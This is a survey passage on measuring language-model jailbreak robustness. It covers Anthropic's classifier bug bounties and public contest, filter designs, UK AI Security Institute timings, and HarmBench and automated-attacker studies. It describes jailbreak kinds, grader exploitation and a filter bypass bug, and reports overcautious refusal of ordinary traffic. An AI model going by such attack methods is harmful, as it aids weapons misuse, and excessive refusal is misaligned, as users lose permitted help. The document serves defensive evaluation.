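Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained answers to more than six.

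However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it much easier to defend than a filter people could use. Many of the highest-scoring attacks also exploited the program that graded the answers, and Sharma and colleagues believe that these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that retraining the classifier could not have fixed. The error let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

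The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the defense removed. The filters provided nearly all the protection against these prompts, which succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with ordinary safety training, 2% with the message filter added and 0.5% with both filters. Even the model with no safety training gave few useful answers, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the filters.

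A more practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In automated tests with held-out jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Detection improved with larger classifiers and more training data. It also generally improved when the researchers disguised the same number of examples in more ways, which supports the case for variety.

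Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week in February 2025. According to an update to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people got answers to all eight questions in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

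If the contest had lasted five days, it would have ended without a complete break. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Four generations of filter

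Anthropic changed its filters after people broke them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared four designs by counting serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing power (oldest design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
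|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, backed by a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, backed by a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the newest design reads Claude's internal activity while Claude writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter for further checking.

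The oldest design used the same basic approach that had survived the original bug bounty, but it now refused far fewer ordinary requests. Four of its 13 weaknesses were universal jailbreaks, which the attackers estimated took an average of 27 hours to find. The design with one combined filter had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

Attackers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the design that combines a small filter with a larger one. But experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. As in Redwood's experiment, a different group of attackers found failures that the usual group had missed. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak.

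Attackers found too few weaknesses to rank the newer designs reliably. If the newest design were exactly as easy to break as the one before it, attackers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that the new designs improved on the oldest is stronger, since the three together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. However, the bounty rules, the test questions and the Claude models behind the filters also changed over the same period.

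The move to a combined filter shows that attacks can reveal flaws in a filter's design as well as supply training data. Attackers had found kinds of attack that worked because the old answer filter could not see the user's message. Cunningham and colleagues responded by letting one filter read both the message and the answer, which did not require a new training method. More examples might have done little for the old answer filter, because it could not recognize some harmful answers without seeing the message.

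The researchers compared candidate components for the newest design on about 7,000 old attacks, written by people whose attacks had never been used in training. Combining the probe with a larger classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe's mistakes were less like the classifier's. Similarly, in Shirali and colleagues' theory, a majority vote fails where its members make the same mistakes. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training data, and adding more did not improve it.

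The newest design also uses much less computing power than the oldest and seems no easier to break. Howe and colleagues' slopes favored attackers when both sides used more computing power on a model of fixed size, but those slopes do not include this kind of saving.

### How long experts need to break successive models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, so its results are a useful check on the companies' own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests since November 2023. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government says that the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

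In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also depended heavily on the subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Protection therefore seems strongest against the dangers that developers worry about most, and a model that resists experts for hours on one subject may fail within minutes on another.

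More capable models were only slightly more resistant to jailbreaks, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to investment in safeguards. On Adversarial NLI, by contrast, general progress in language models raised scores without any further rounds of adversarial data collection. Models with openly published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, perhaps partly because anyone can run them without the developer's filters.

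Seven hours is a big improvement on ten minutes, but it is only about one working day for an expert. Participants in Anthropic's public contest spent an average of 11 hours each, and most had no guarantee of being paid. Universal jailbreaks can also be shared. If one person spends 30 hours finding one and gives it to a thousand others, the search works out to less than two minutes per user.

Making attackers search longer helps a company most when it is monitoring for attacks. An attacker who needs hours of failed attempts is more likely to trigger an alarm, and the company may repair the weakness before many people can use it. Majumdar and Chavan model this situation as a simplified contest.

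### Newer models against published attacks

A model might do well on a public benchmark only because its developers trained it on the same requests. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research that includes original experiments. They wrote a new set of harmful requests that overlapped little with HarmBench, a public benchmark from early 2024, and fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench to see how much direct exposure would help.

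The older models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the newer ones were OpenAI's o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the attack success rate for each group, averaged over 13 published attacks and the group's two models.

| Models | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

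Attacks succeeded less often against the newer models than against the older ones, by 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 points on the new requests. Xu and colleagues print these differences as percentages, but the relative reductions are 67% and 61%. The newer models therefore improved almost as much on unfamiliar requests as on the benchmark, and the improvement was larger than that from fine-tuning on the benchmark.

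The fine-tuned models also did almost as well on the new requests as on the ones they had trained on, so these repairs extended beyond the sampled requests. However, the fine-tuning figures may contain an error. All 13 results for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench are identical to those for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests, which suggests that someone copied a column into the wrong place. Without those two columns, the figures are 36.0% on HarmBench and 37.1% on the new requests, so the newer models still do better.

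The new set contained unfamiliar requests but used the same 13 attack methods. Most of these methods were already public, so developers of the newer models could have trained against many of them. The experiment shows that robustness carries over to new harmful subjects, but it provides little evidence of broad robustness because it included no held-out attacks.

Average success rates across attack methods also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the best method. On HarmBench, one published method succeeded on 79.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini. On the new requests, the best method succeeded on 50% against Claude and 76% against o1-mini.

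Newer models are not necessarily more robust either. The same 13 attacks succeeded about 62% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, two large models released in late 2024 and 2025, compared with 59% against GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023.

The defenses in the survey also had gaps. Xu and colleagues added a filter that reads a model's internal activity to two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The filter stopped more than 95% of the successful attacks from 11 of the 13 methods. It stopped only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama for a method that works through a longer conversation.

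### Anthropic's 2026 models against an automated attacker

A more recent evaluation, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using another language model as the attacker and no human experts. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table shows success rates for three kinds of attack.

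| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed changes to the text of a request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed attacks almost always failed across nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies still worked on 5 to 9% of requests, usually within the first one or two steps. This is much faster than the hours the UK experts needed, but the experts were looking for a method that worked on many questions, while Franco's attacker needed only one harmful answer at a time.

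Fixed attacks almost always failed, as expected if developers had patched their systems against known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded, so the patches did not cover every weakness an attacker could find by changing approach.

Robustness did not always improve between versions. Averaged over the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Franco used a newer language model as the attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the increase may come from a stronger attacker. Nobody has rerun the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

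Part of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. It replied to 56% of the prompts in these two kinds of attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a reply, repeated rewriting succeeded at similar rates against all three models, from 9.7% for Fable 5 to 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewrite still succeeded much less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%). The evaluation used only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 also left more harmless ones unanswered.

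If Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade, it has lost protection that Fable 5 had, which would be a failure of retention in the broad sense. The results on child safety suggest how narrow a repair can be. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of repeated rewriting on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which Franco reads as evidence that targeted repairs work. But the success rate of a single persuasive rewrite rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, and the total number of successes for the two attacks hardly changed, falling from 77 to 75.

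The models also had different weak spots. Opus 4.8 did worst on requests for technical help, such as exploiting software flaws, where the Fable models almost never failed. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 on misinformation. Old attacks on one model may poorly predict where the next one will fail.

### Several changes at once

Redwood's researchers changed the training data but kept the type of classifier and the number of examples fixed, so they could credit the data with making failures harder to find. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a released chatbot. Between versions, a company may add attack data, enlarge the model, change its filters and train it to reason about safety rules, all at once.

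Xu and colleagues suggest three causes for the newer models' robustness: reasoning about safety before answering, extensive testing by outside attackers, and several layers of defense. Their experiments make it unlikely that exposure to HarmBench explains the whole improvement, but they do not show how much each of the three causes contributed. Model size could also matter. The two older models have about seven billion parameters each, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the sizes of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

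OpenAI's reported gains after training on attacks from GPT-Red raise the same problem. Even Anthropic's test with parts of the defense removed shows only how much the filters contributed, not how much of their success came from attack data and how much from the constitution, the ordinary examples or the underlying language models.

Monitoring makes the cause even harder to identify. If a company starts suspending accounts after a few suspicious messages and changes nothing else, attackers will need more time and more accounts to find a jailbreak. The measured difficulty of attack will rise, even though the model still fails on the same inputs.
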